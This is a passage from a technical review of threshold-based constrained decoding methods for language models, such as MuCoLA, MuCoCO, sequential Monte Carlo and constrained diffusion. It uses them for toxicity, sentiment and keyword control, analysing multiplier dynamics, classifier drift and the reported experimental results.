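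The classifier must also be calibrated on the texts that the system generates. Because the sampler favours texts that the classifier rates as harmless, it also favours texts whose toxicity the classifier underestimates. Practitioners should therefore check calibration on the system's outputs, preferably against human ratings.

Some scores aren't probabilities. Safe RLHF's cost model, for example, learns largely from comparisons between responses, and a cost of zero is meant to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that such a model can give a safe response a positive cost just because it is slightly more harmful than another safe response. This can happen, but the training objective, as Peng and colleagues describe it, also uses labels to push the costs of safe responses below zero and those of unsafe responses above it. We should therefore measure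 how well zero works as a threshold for each cost model.

Results aren't always sensitive to the exact threshold. *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying how likely a language model is to violate a constraint, varied the threshold on Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, from 0.4 to 0.8. The number of prompts that the tool classed as risky, out of 318, fell from 251 to 227 for Gemma-3-12B and from 243 to 201 for Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the threshold changed the classification of at most 13% of the prompts. This range doesn't include strict thresholds such as 0.1 or 0.01, where calibration errors can be large relative to the threshold.

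Even when the toxicity score is accurate, whether a sentence is acceptable depends on context. Chen and colleagues observe that a sentence with a toxicity of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation but acceptable in historical research.

### When the classifier changes

A threshold such as "toxicity below 0.5" can admit different texts at different times, because the classifier's scores can change. RealToxicityPrompts is a dataset of about 100,000 web sentences used to test language models for toxicity, and its creators scored it with Perspective API before September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts with Perspective API in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the prompts' mean toxicity fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

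The full sentences show roughly how far the scale had moved. The dataset contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the original range, so a threshold of 0.5 originally accepted half of them. After rescoring, the same threshold accepted 75%, so a system that kept it would have become considerably more permissive. A threshold of 0.25 now accepts about half.

Matching shares in this way restores the old threshold only if the update kept the texts in the same order. The update changed the order of some texts, since most of the prompts that crossed 0.5 moved down but 232 moved up.

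Rescoring also changed comparisons between systems. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs from HELM, a benchmark that then covered 37 language models, when it had been running for only about six months. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, where first place is the least toxic. For UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, the average worst-case toxicity over 25 continuations fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, even though the texts were the same. Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of nontoxic prompts also depends on the 2021 version of Perspective.

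Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained such large differences. They recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed control set to detect changes. Practitioners who use an open classifier can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of the exact version they used.

Perspective will be unavailable after December 31, 2026. Its operator, Google's Jigsaw unit, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it won't provide direct migration support. Before the shutdown, a team that uses a threshold on Perspective scores can score a sample of its own outputs with both Perspective and the replacement classifier, then find the new threshold that accepts the same share. Texts that pass only one of the two thresholds need human ratings, since no threshold on the new score will reproduce the old decisions for all of them.

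## Enforcing thresholds while the text is being generated

MuCoCO and MuCoLA use gradient descent to search for text that meets the thresholds, and they adjust the weights during the search. Each weight rises while the text violates the corresponding threshold and falls once the text meets it.

### Weights that move with the text

Both methods use the Lagrangian as their energy, with one multiplier for each threshold:

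E(y, λ) = −log P(y | x) + Σᵢ λᵢ (fᵢ(y) − εᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

For a given text, the largest E that any choice of multipliers can produce depends on whether the text meets every threshold. If it does, no term in the sum can be positive, so setting every multiplier to zero maximizes E and leaves −log P. If the text violates a threshold, raising that threshold's multiplier raises E without limit. The text with the lowest maximum E is therefore the most probable text that meets every threshold.

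The dual problem has the same two steps in the opposite order. This is why, in the earlier example, its weight of 11.8 selected text A (60 nats, toxicity 0.90) or text C (70 nats, toxicity 0.05), but never text B (66 nats, toxicity 0.45).

An algorithm can't raise a multiplier to infinity for every candidate, so it takes small steps in both directions. The derivative of E with respect to λᵢ is fᵢ − εᵢ, the size of the violation. The text moves down the gradient of E and the multipliers move up. In MuCoLA, the text follows the Langevin update given earlier, and each multiplier changes as follows:

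λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ + α (fᵢ − εᵢ) )

Here α is the multiplier's step size. With α = 1 and a threshold ε of 0.1, a text with a toxicity of 0.9 raises λ by 0.8 at each update, and one with a toxicity of 0.05 lowers it by 0.05. The threshold affects the text only through λ, because the term λε is the same for every text and so drops out of the text's gradient.

Kumar and colleagues credit the method to John Platt and Alan Barr, who described it in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988).

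### Oscillation and damping

The multiplier responds to past violations, so it tends to react too late. It is highest when the text reaches the threshold, so it keeps pushing the text further than necessary. While the text stays below the threshold, the multiplier shrinks until fluency dominates again and the text drifts back over the threshold.

Texts A, B and C show an extreme case. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, α is 1, and the search finds the lowest-energy text after every update. The search starts at A, where each update adds 0.4 to λ. After 30 updates λ is 12, and the search moves to C. The next update subtracts 0.45 from λ, and the search returns to A. From then on it switches between A and C and never reaches B. A gradient search makes smaller moves and might pass through B, which is a good reason to save intermediate texts.

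MuCoCO reduces the oscillation with a damping term. In the text's gradient, it replaces each multiplier with

λᵢ + d (fᵢ − εᵢ)

where d is a constant, set to 1 in all of the paper's experiments. A violation then increases the push immediately, before λ has had time to grow, and the push weakens as soon as the text meets the threshold.

Kumar and colleagues write that d changes only the speed of convergence and not the final text. This is true if the search would also settle without damping, but damping can change which text has the lowest energy. The damped gradient is the gradient of E plus a quadratic penalty, (d/2)(f − ε)². With λ = 12 and d = 10, the energies of A, B and C are 65.6, 65.4 and 65.6, so B has the lowest energy, a result that is impossible with any fixed weight on toxicity. In this example d has to be at least 7.9 for this, so MuCoCO's value of 1 would be too small.

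When λ is zero and the text is below the threshold, the damped weight is negative, so the gradient would make the text more toxic. To prevent this, an implementation should keep the combined weight at zero or above, a safeguard the paper doesn't mention.

### MuCoCO step by step

MuCoCO searches for a single best text and adds no noise. At each position it keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary, starting with equal probabilities. The models receive the most probable token at each position. Each update then multiplies every probability by exp(−η × gradient) and rescales the probabilities at each position to add up to one. The step size η is 50 for the text, and the step size for the multipliers is 2.

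The search lasts 100 steps. If the thresholds are strict from the start, the text quickly satisfies the classifiers but isn't fluent. Kumar and colleagues therefore begin with thresholds loose enough for any text to pass, so that only fluency matters. They tighten the thresholds linearly from step 40 to step 80 and then hold them constant.

For formality, the threshold on −log p falls from 10 to 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. A sentence with a 10% probability of being formal has a −log p of 2.3, so it first violates the threshold at step 74. If the sentence didn't change, its multiplier would reach about 13 by step 80. The formality classifier therefore influences such a sentence only in the last quarter of the search.

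MuCoCO saves the intermediate texts and keeps the one that meets the most thresholds, using −log P to break ties. It repeats the search for 11 lengths, from five tokens shorter than the model's ordinary output to five tokens longer. Among the results that meet every threshold, it returns the one with the lowest −log P. If no result meets them all, it returns the one with the lowest −log P overall, so a returned text can violate a threshold.

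Decoding about 1,200 sentences took 90 minutes on one GPU, or 4.5 seconds per sentence. FUDGE took about 20 minutes, and ordinary beam search took 2 to 5 minutes.

### MuCoLA step by step

MuCoLA starts the multipliers at zero and normally updates them only every 20 steps, with a step size of 1. Kumar and colleagues chose this schedule to keep the multipliers from fluctuating early on, when the noise is still strong. The 250-step limit allows 12 scheduled updates.

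Because the projection returns every vector to the nearest token embedding, a small step often changes nothing. The algorithm deals with a stalled text in two ways:

- If the text violates a threshold, the algorithm updates that multiplier at every step until the text starts changing again.
- If the text meets every threshold, the algorithm gradually increases the text's step size over 40 steps. If the text still doesn't change, the algorithm accepts it and stops.

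If the run does not stop early, MuCoLA returns the most probable text that occurred at least five times. If there is no such text, the run counts as a failure and the algorithm restarts.

The paper is inconsistent about how to choose the final text. Its pseudocode returns the most probable text that meets all the thresholds, but the implementation notes mention only probability and repetition. The pseudocode is the better guide for reimplementing this step.

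### The fallback can violate the threshold

If the restarts also fail, MuCoLA returns an ordinary, unsteered sample from the language model, "irrespective of the constraint satisfaction", as Kumar and colleagues put it. They wanted to avoid returning half-finished text, a reasonable choice when fluency matters most. It is the wrong default for a safety requirement, because a user who asked for toxicity below 0.01 may receive unfiltered text without warning.

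The fallback is also likely to be needed most often on difficult prompts, where unsteered text is more often toxic. If 5% of requests end in the fallback and 20% of those texts violate the threshold, 1% of all outputs violate it.

Some combinations of requirements are very hard to satisfy. MuCoLA failed about 90% of the time when Kumar and colleagues asked for positive text containing a typically negative keyword, or negative text containing a typically positive one. If no text can meet a threshold, its multiplier keeps growing.

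A deployed system should score the final text once more, however it was produced. If the text fails, the system should return an error or a prewritten reply. It should also record how often this happens, since a high rate suggests that the threshold is too strict or the search too weak.

### Differences in scale become differences in speed

With thresholds, the user doesn't have to put the scores on a common scale, but the scales still determine how quickly the multipliers grow. After k updates on a text whose score doesn't change, the multiplier is

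λ = α · k · (f − ε)

If a draft's words keep changing while its toxicity stays at 0.9, above a threshold of 0.1, the draft never stalls and so gets only the scheduled updates. The next table shows how long λ takes in this case to reach the weights that the earlier 20- and 50-token examples required.

| Score | Violation | Length | Weight needed | Updates | Reached at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
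| p | 0.80 | 20 tokens | 3.53 | 5 | 100 |
| p | 0.80 | 50 tokens | 8.82 | 12 | 240 |
| −log(1 − p) | 2.20 | 20 tokens | 1.33 | 1 | 20 |
| −log(1 − p) | 2.20 | 50 tokens | 3.33 | 2 | 40 |

The requirement is the same with both scores, but when the weight becomes large enough, the 50-token text has only ten steps left with the raw probability, compared with 210 with the log score. With the raw probability, the noise is also at its minimum by then, so the search explores very little.

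A change of unit has an even larger effect. Multiplying a score and its threshold by a factor *a* makes the required weight *a* times smaller and each update *a* times larger, so λ reaches the required weight *a*² times as fast. To keep the same behaviour, the user has to divide both the step size α and the damping constant *d* by *a*². Switching from probabilities to percentages (*a* = 100) therefore requires a step size 10,000 times smaller. With the old step size, the first update would set λ to 80 when 0.035 would be enough.

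Thresholds replace the problem of tuning weights with the milder one of tuning step sizes. A poorly chosen weight gives the wrong trade-off however long the search runs, but the search can still reach an acceptable text with a poor step size if it has enough time. MuCoLA's limit of 250 steps often doesn't allow enough. A practical starting point is to give each score its own step size α, chosen so that a typical violation produces a useful weight within a few updates.

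### Are the outputs samples from the language model?

Kumar and colleagues argue that once a text meets its thresholds, the multipliers fall to zero and E becomes −log P, so the final output is a true sample from the language model P. They attribute MuCoLA's fluency to this. For toxicity, the published settings don't support the argument.

The score −log(1 − p) can't go below zero, so an update can lower λ by at most αε. In the main toxicity experiment, the threshold on p was 0.01, so the maximum decrease was about 0.01 per update. A single update at a toxicity of 0.9 raises λ by 2.3, and bringing it back to zero would take at least 228 updates. A run has only 12 scheduled updates, and extra updates occur only while the threshold is violated. So once λ has risen substantially, the energy keeps penalizing toxicity until the end of the run.

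If λ did fall to zero, the energy would be −log P for toxic texts too, and nothing would keep the sampler below the threshold. The user wants to sample from P restricted to acceptable texts. A finite multiplier cannot produce the energy of that distribution, which is −log P below the threshold and infinite above it.

The projection step is another problem. Du and colleagues ran MuCoLA on GPT-2's own distribution with no classifier, the case Kumar and colleagues describe, where E equals −log P. They compared its energies with the average energy of 2,000 ordinary GPT-2 samples. MuCoLA's energy dropped at first but never settled at that average, while two samplers with an acceptance test did.

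MuCoLA's rules for stopping and choosing a text also affect the result. Taking the most probable of several generated texts favours high-probability texts over typical ones. The multipliers depend on the whole history of the run, so two runs that reach the same text can continue with different energies. The distribution of MuCoLA's outputs is therefore unknown. The outputs may still be good text, but they can't be used to estimate, for instance, how often a language model's acceptable continuations mention a topic.

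A more reliable approach is to use the moving multipliers only to find a useful weight, then freeze it and switch to a correct sampler. Du and colleagues' sampler uses the gradient to estimate how each token replacement would change the energy. It favours replacements that lower the energy and have embeddings close to the current token's. At first it can change many positions at once. Once a sentence has formed, it proposes at most one change per step, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing, so the researchers switch to a variant that always proposes one new token. A Metropolis–Hastings test corrects the errors in the estimates.

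With λ frozen, the target is an exponential tilt of P. Discarding the texts above the threshold and resampling the rest with weights exp(λf) restores the relative probabilities they had under P. With λ = 3.5 and a threshold of 0.1 on the raw probability, these weights differ by a factor of at most 1.42, so the correction is small.

### Moving multipliers enforce an average

*Constrained Sampling with Primal-Dual Langevin Monte Carlo* (Chamon, Karimi and Korba, 2024) analyzes almost the same pair of updates for continuous variables. Its algorithm takes one noisy step to update the sample, then one step to update the multiplier using only the current sample's score. The paper proves that the samples approach an exponential tilt of the original distribution, which is the closest distribution to the original among those whose mean score meets the threshold. The threshold is therefore guaranteed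 only on average.

A short calculation shows why multipliers control an average. Each update leaves λ at or above its previous value plus α(f − ε). Adding up K updates, starting from zero, gives

mean of f over the updates ≤ ε + λ_K / (αK)

where λ_K is the final multiplier. If λ stays bounded, the last term vanishes in a long run, and the mean score ends up at or below the threshold. Individual samples can be anywhere. In a MuCoLA run with 12 updates and a final λ of 4.4, the last term is 0.37, so even the limit on the average is too loose to be useful.

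The proofs also require conditions that language models don't meet. The main theorem assumes that the energy and the scores are convex. Chamon and colleagues relax this assumption for a variant that takes many sampling steps between multiplier updates, but their proof still requires a continuous space and smooth functions, whereas MuCoLA jumps between token embeddings.

Their first experiment used such an algorithm to enforce a per-sample rule when sampling from a normal distribution restricted to values from 1 to 3. They gave values outside the interval a positive penalty and required the mean penalty to be zero, which is possible only if the whole distribution lies inside the interval. After a finite run, 2% of the samples were still outside, but the mean was accurate, at 1.508 compared with a true value of 1.510. Two methods that keep every sample inside put too many near the edges, and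 their means were 1.488 and 1.470.

Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* that no finite penalty weight can make every sample comply. This is the continuous version of the earlier observation that no finite weight rules out A. Their algorithm instead keeps two copies of each sample. It runs Langevin dynamics on the first, moves the second to the nearest acceptable point after every step, and uses a multiplier to pull the two together. It outputs the second copy, which always complies.

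The method was developed for physical simulations, where finding the nearest acceptable point can be easy. For example, a state with the wrong total energy only needs rescaling. No comparable formula gives the nearest text with a toxicity below 0.1.

### Drawing texts until one passes

Rejection sampling draws texts from the language model until one scores at or below the classifier threshold. This samples exactly from P restricted to acceptable texts, needs no gradients, and works with any classifier. If the system declines to answer after a fixed number of failed attempts, it never returns a text that the classifier scores above the threshold.

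Rejection sampling takes 1/P(A) draws on average to produce an acceptable sample, where P(A) is the probability that an ordinary sample is acceptable. MuCoLA takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation, so rejection sampling is faster when more than about 5% to 7% of ordinary samples are acceptable, ignoring scoring time.

For toxicity, the share of samples that pass is usually much higher. GPT-2 Large generated at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 52% of nontoxic prompts. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, that chance would be about 3%, and rejection sampling would need 1.03 draws on average. A stricter threshold or a provocative prompt increases the number of draws, but gradient search is worth its complexity only if the acceptance rate is far lower.

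Rejection becomes impractical when acceptable texts are very rare, for example when a sentence has to contain five given keywords. If a language model produces such a sentence once in 100,000 attempts, rejection takes 100,000 draws on average to find one.

### Dropping bad drafts early

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the waste by judging texts before they are finished. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, run several partial texts in parallel, usually ten, and repeat three steps:

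1. Extend each partial text by a token.
2. Multiply its weight by the change in its estimated promise.
3. Draw a new set of ten from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights, so that promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear.

To limit random losses, they carry out the third step only when a few texts hold most of the total weight.

For toxicity, the estimate could come from a classifier for unfinished text, like the one in FUDGE. Suppose that five of ten drafts have an estimated 90% chance of being acceptable when finished, and the other five have a 10% chance. On average, each of the first five gets 1.8 copies and each of the others gets 0.2. Once the texts are complete, the actual threshold replaces the estimate, and any text whose toxicity exceeds it gets a weight of zero. Acceptable texts have their weights divided by 0.9 if they came from the first group and by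 0.1 if they came from the second. This compensates for the early selection, so poor estimates waste computation but don't change the target.

The correction matters even for rules that a program can check at every token. Lipkin and colleagues give an example with two-letter strings. The first letter is "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1. The only permitted second letter has a probability of 0.01 after "a" and 0.99 after "b". A token-by-token filter starts with "a" 90% of the time and then forces the permitted letter. Without the filter, only 8% of the model's rule-following strings would start with "a". Sequential Monte Carlo corrects this by giving strings that start with "a" a weight of 0.01 and strings that start with "b" a weight of 0.99.

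With a limited number of drafts, the estimated distribution is biased, but it converges to the right one as the number of drafts grows (*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). If all the drafts fail the final check, the system has to try again or decline.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on code, database queries, planning goals and molecules, so they don't report on toxicity violations. On the planning task, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6% to 42%. On three of the four tasks, five drafts with copying did at least as well as 50 drafts weighted only at the end. Apart from generating several drafts, the main extra computation was running the checks, which rarely took more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

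Another option is to start from an acceptable text and revise it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) does this for grammar rules, using a Metropolis–Hastings test to reach the correct restricted distribution. A simple version works for toxicity when the length is fixed. The system picks a random position, uses the language model to rewrite everything from there on, and keeps the new ending only if the whole text meets the threshold. The language-model probabilities cancel in the acceptance formula, so the threshold check is the only test. However, successive texts resemble each other, and the system must first find an acceptable text.

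### Projection in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked or random sequence and fills in the whole text over many steps. Like MuCoLA, it has a complete draft to score during generation. *Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (Cardei, Christopher and colleagues, 2025) uses that draft to enforce a threshold at every step.

After each step, the model has a set of token probabilities x. The method looks for probabilities y that are as close as possible to x and whose most likely text meets the threshold. It does so by minimizing an augmented Lagrangian:

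KL(x‖y) + λ · v + (μ/2) · v², where v = max(0, f − ε)

The quadratic term has the same role as MuCoCO's damping, except that it disappears below the threshold. The algorithm takes several gradient steps on y, raises λ by μ times the remaining violation, increases μ up to a limit, and repeats until the violation is small enough. (The printed pseudocode continues while the violation is below the tolerance, which must be a misprint.) With MuCoLA's schedule, by contrast, the run can end before the multiplier is large enough.

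Cardei and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 samples, using prompts with a toxicity above 0.5. The table gives the share of outputs above each toxicity level. The perplexities come from GPT-2 XL.

| System | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 33.2% | 21.6% | 13.1% | 18.8 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1% | 8.4% | 4.0% | 46.4 |
| Diffusion model, unsteered | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% | 46.7 |
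| Diffusion model, threshold 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 61.6 |
| Diffusion model, threshold 0.50 | – | 0% | 0% | 59.4 |
| Diffusion model, threshold 0.75 | – | – | 0% | 54.9 |

Zero violations in 1,000 samples means that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The optimizer evidently works as intended, but the violation rates come from a surrogate classifier, apparently the same one that guided the projection. The outputs therefore satisfy that classifier, but people or another classifier might still find some of them toxic. In their molecule experiment, by contrast, Cardei and colleagues used a separate program to judge the results.

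The thresholds raised mean perplexity by 17% to 32%, but a language model acting as judge rated coherence slightly higher, at 20.2 to 20.9 compared with 20.0 without them. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 42.7, so most of the loss in quality comes from using this small diffusion model. The projection also adds computation, since one generation step can require many gradient steps through the classifier.

Outputs that meet the threshold are also not necessarily representative of the model's acceptable texts. Blanke and colleagues warn that repeated projection can trap a sampler in a small part of the acceptable region when that region has an irregular shape. The set of nontoxic texts surely has such a shape.

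The comparison leaves out rejection sampling. About two thirds of GPT-2's unsteered outputs were at or below 0.25. If the acceptance rate were the same for every prompt, rejection sampling would need 1.5 draws on average to reach zero violations on the same classifier. The real average would be higher because some prompts rarely lead to acceptable text, and projection could be worth the computation for those prompts.

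## What experiments show about weights and thresholds

Methods with thresholds have done well on several tasks. But they also differ from competing methods in their samplers, scores and selection rules, so it is unclear from the published results how much of the improvement comes from the thresholds.

### MuCoLA's toxicity test

For their main test of MuCoLA, Kumar and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment with GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 nontoxic prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt. They set the toxicity threshold to 0.01 on their own classifier, and Perspective API again scored the results.

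| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average worst toxicity | Perplexity | Grammatical | Distinct token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 52.0% | 0.527 | 25.45 | 88.3% | 0.85 |
| FUDGE | 37.1% | 0.437 | 12.97 | 88.5% | 0.78 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 0.363 | 60.03 | 85.5% | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 11.8% | 0.302 | 38.20 | 89.8% | 0.82 |
| MuCoLA | 8.8% | 0.308 | 29.92 | 88.2% | 0.82 |

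The last column measures diversity as the number of different two-token sequences relative to the length of the text. MuCoLA had the fewest prompts with a toxic continuation and the perplexity closest to GPT-2's. (The paper's caption gives the unsteered perplexity as 38.6, which would make DExperts the closest. But 38.6 is GPT-2's perplexity in the sentiment experiment, so the caption is probably wrong.)

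Human raters saw almost no difference between MuCoLA and DExperts. They judged MuCoLA's text less toxic in 8.5% of comparisons and DExperts' text less toxic in 9.5%, with the rest tied. They judged MuCoLA's text more fluent in 22.5% of comparisons and DExperts' text more fluent in 23%.

This comparison is a poor test of a weight against a threshold. DExperts has a fixed, hand-set strength, but it only roughly approximates sampling from a weighted energy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that DExperts combines the models' probabilities token by token and omits the correction that would remove the resulting bias. A better sampler might produce better results with the same weight.

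In the BOLT experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues found that MuCoLA reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by only 54%, compared with 83% in the original test. The prompts were different, and Perspective may have changed between the two tests. An earlier change to Perspective could also have exaggerated MuCoLA's benefit in the original test. GPT-2's 52% is the same figure that the DExperts paper had published a year earlier, so Kumar and colleagues may have reused the old scores for GPT-2 while scoring MuCoLA's texts with a newer version of Perspective.

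### Why a threshold of 0.01 leaves toxic text

The 8.8% is a share of prompts, not of continuations. If all continuations were independent and equally likely to be toxic, each would have about a 0.4% chance of being toxic with MuCoLA and a 2.9% chance without steering.

Even so, some toxic text remains. One reason is that the threshold applies to Kumar and colleagues' classifier, while Perspective is a different model with its own training data and scale. A text can score below 0.01 on their classifier and above 0.5 on Perspective, and the search tends to find texts whose toxicity their classifier underestimates.

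Some outputs probably fail the guiding classifier's threshold too, because MuCoLA returns unsteered text when its search fails. Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the search failed in the toxicity test. If it failed in 13% of runs, and the resulting texts were as toxic as GPT-2's usual output, those failures would account for the entire 0.4%.

Pynadath and Zhang's rerun of MuCoLA suggests that failures on this scale are realistic. Its outputs averaged 0.098 for toxicity on the classifier that guided them. If the threshold was still 0.01, at least about 9% of the outputs exceeded it, since no output can score above 1 and those under the threshold score close to 0. This supports the view of Cardei and colleagues that energy-based methods are less suitable when every output has to comply.

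### Changing the threshold

Kumar and colleagues also tried four thresholds on 100 prompts. The third column below converts their results to a rate per continuation, again assuming equal and independent chances.

| Threshold | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Distinct token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.8% | 1.2% | 32.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 0.9% | 33.0 | 0.85 |
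| 0.1 | 15.8% | 0.7% | 31.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.4% | 28.8 | 0.82 |

Stricter thresholds gave less toxic text, as they should. With 100 prompts, each percentage in the second column has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The overall drop from 26.8% to 9.4% is therefore probably real, but any single step could be due to chance. (Shares of exactly 100 prompts would be whole percentages, so some detail of the test must differ from the description.)

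Threshold values don't carry over from one classifier to another. Making the threshold 50 times stricter reduced the rate of toxic continuations by a factor of about three when measured by Perspective, a different classifier. A user who wants a particular rate on Perspective would have to try several thresholds, much as they would try several weights.

### The cost in fluency and diversity

Kumar and colleagues conclude from this test that MuCoLA "does not trade-off fluency and controllability". Perplexity stayed about the same across thresholds, but the test was too noisy to rule out a moderate loss of fluency. When they kept the threshold at 0.01 and started the search from zeros instead of random tokens, perplexity rose from 28.8 to 35.3, a larger change than any threshold produced.

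Perplexity also doesn't capture the kind of damage that MuCoLA tends to do. As the threshold became stricter, perplexity and the number of distinct token pairs both fell slightly, as they would if the text became more repetitive.

The problem is much clearer in longer outputs. In a sentiment experiment with 50-token texts, MuCoLA's perplexity was 15.3 with a classifier trained on film reviews, compared with 36.3 for unsteered GPT-2. Kumar and colleagues rank methods by how close their perplexity is to that of unsteered text, so 15.3 is a poor result by their standard. Diversity, measured with three-token sequences, fell from 0.94 to 0.76. One sample text describes its writer twice as "a big fan" of *The Big Lebowski*.

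Ordinary samples from the same language model were less repetitive than MuCoLA's outputs, so the high probability that language models assign to repeated sequences doesn't fully explain the repetition. The repetition is further evidence that MuCoLA's outputs are not true samples from the language model.

Length also matters in a comparison of MuCoLA and DExperts, which used similarly trained pairs of language models, one for positive text and one for negative. DExperts combined its pair with GPT-2 in the usual way, while MuCoLA required the text to be more probable under the positive model than under the negative one.

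| Length | Positive, DExperts | Positive, MuCoLA | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, DExperts | Perplexity, MuCoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens | 94.9% | 94.0% | 54.9 | 75.2 | 41.4 |
| 20 tokens | 95.4% | 93.7% | 38.6 | 55.4 | 32.2 |
| 50 tokens | 99.5% | 84.7% | 36.3 | 39.5 | 28.2 |

At 12 and 20 tokens, MuCoLA and DExperts controlled the attribute about equally well, and MuCoLA stayed closer to the perplexity of unsteered text. At 50 tokens, DExperts did better on both measures. This is one of the fairer comparisons in the paper because the attribute models are so similar, but the methods still differ in both the sampler and the form of control.

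The sentiment experiment illustrates one practical advantage of thresholds, which is that a second classifier can be added without choosing a weight for it. Kumar and colleagues used one classifier trained on film reviews and another trained on Yelp reviews. Used separately, they gave 88% and 83% positive texts at 20 tokens. With a threshold on each, 96% of texts were positive. However, both scores were log-probabilities of positive sentiment, so equal weights would have been an obvious first guess. The experiment doesn't test scores with different scales.

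### MuCoLA and COLD on keywords

Thresholds are a natural fit for keywords, because a word is either in the text or not. MuCoLA measures how close the text is to containing a word w in three steps:

1. At each position, it turns the squared distances between the current embedding and every token's embedding into probabilities, with nearer tokens getting higher ones.
2. It picks a position at random, favouring those where w already has a high probability.
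3. It takes −log of the probability of w at that position as the score.

When the word w is at the chosen position, the score has a known value that depends only on w. Kumar and colleagues set each word's threshold 0.1 above this value. In the embedding tables they examined, the score was always higher when the word was absent than when it was present, so a suitable threshold can separate the two cases.

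The experiment used CommonGen, a task where the system has to write a sentence containing four or five given words. COLD's results came from earlier work.

| Method | Keyword coverage | Perplexity | Human fluency rating (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroLogic, a beam-search method | 91.0% | 28.61 | 2.53 |
| COLD | 94.5% | 54.98 | 2.07 |
| MuCoLA | 99.7% | 23.50 | 2.29 |

Kumar and colleagues define coverage as the share of outputs that contain every keyword. But the averages of 4.24 keywords per text for COLD and 4.49 for MuCoLA make sense only if coverage is the share of keywords that appear.

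MuCoLA clearly did better than COLD, but the two systems differ in much more than thresholds and weights:

- **Keyword score:** COLD uses its n-gram similarity term, and MuCoLA uses the distance described above.
- **Other energy terms:** COLD adds terms such as future-token prediction, with the hand-picked weights described earlier.
- **Representation:** COLD updates logits, and MuCoLA updates embeddings.
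- **Selection:** MuCoLA makes several attempts at each of three lengths (10, 20 and 40 tokens). From the texts that contain all the keywords, it keeps the one with the lowest perplexity.

The selection rule alone could explain much of the difference in perplexity, since the rule itself selects texts by perplexity. GPT-2 also extends the shorter texts to as many as 40 tokens by ordinary generation, so up to 30 tokens of a text can be unsteered. This makes the whole text look more fluent. COLD can extend its texts too.

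When Liu and colleagues ran both systems on CommonGen, coverage was almost the same as before, at 94.7% for COLD and 99.8% for MuCoLA. But COLD now had the lower perplexity, 18.55 against 25.94. COLD also repeated three-token sequences about ten times as often as MuCoLA, which probably lowered its perplexity. MuCoLA's advantage in coverage is therefore well supported, unlike its advantage in perplexity.

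In a translation task with 414 English sentences, MuCoLA also raised the share of required terms that appeared in the German translation from 85.3% to 100%, while BLEU stayed about the same (32.9 without the requirement and 33.1 with it).

### Results from other groups

Liu and colleagues ran COLD and MuCoLA as baselines for their method, BOLT, and Pynadath and Zhang did the same for theirs, DAB. Each cell in the next table gives a measure of control, followed by perplexity. Higher control figures are better for sentiment and keywords, but lower ones are better for toxicity.

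| Task and source | COLD | MuCoLA | BOLT | DAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BOLT paper | 55%, 9.1 | 87%, 11.4 | 80%, 8.1 | – |
| Sentiment, DAB paper | 52%, 15.9 | 84%, 34.8 | 75%, 9.9 | 89%, 11.8 |
| Toxicity, BOLT paper | 23.9%, 17.1 | 14.2%, 35.1 | 11.1%, 12.8 | – |
| Toxicity, DAB paper | 10.2%, 38.9 | 7.6%, 58.0 | 6.8%, 27.3 | 6.8%, 25.6 |
| Topic keywords, BOLT paper | 100%, 15.9 | 100%, 125.0 | 100%, 8.9 | – |
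| Topic keywords, DAB paper | 100%, 242.0 | 100%, 475.3 | 99.1%, 32.0 | 99.0%, 23.4 |

The two papers define some measures differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row. COLD had lower perplexity than MuCoLA in all six rows, while MuCoLA had better control of sentiment and toxicity. The two methods may just be at different points on the same trade-off between perplexity and control. A larger weight on COLD's classifier might have given it MuCoLA's level of control, but neither paper reports trying this. Liu and colleagues used COLD's default settings, which its developers had chosen for other tasks.

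The difference in toxicity between COLD and MuCoLA was smaller in human ratings than in Perspective scores. In Liu and colleagues' human evaluation, raters labelled 16.9% of COLD's texts and 16.0% of MuCoLA's as toxic. They chose COLD's text as the most fluent of three in 31.5% of cases and MuCoLA's in 17.5%.

MuCoLA also seems hard to reproduce. In *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, Ashok and Póczos (2024) report that they wrote their own version and had MuCoLA's original developers check it. With GPT-2, this version failed to produce fluent text in most cases.

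### MuCoCO's results

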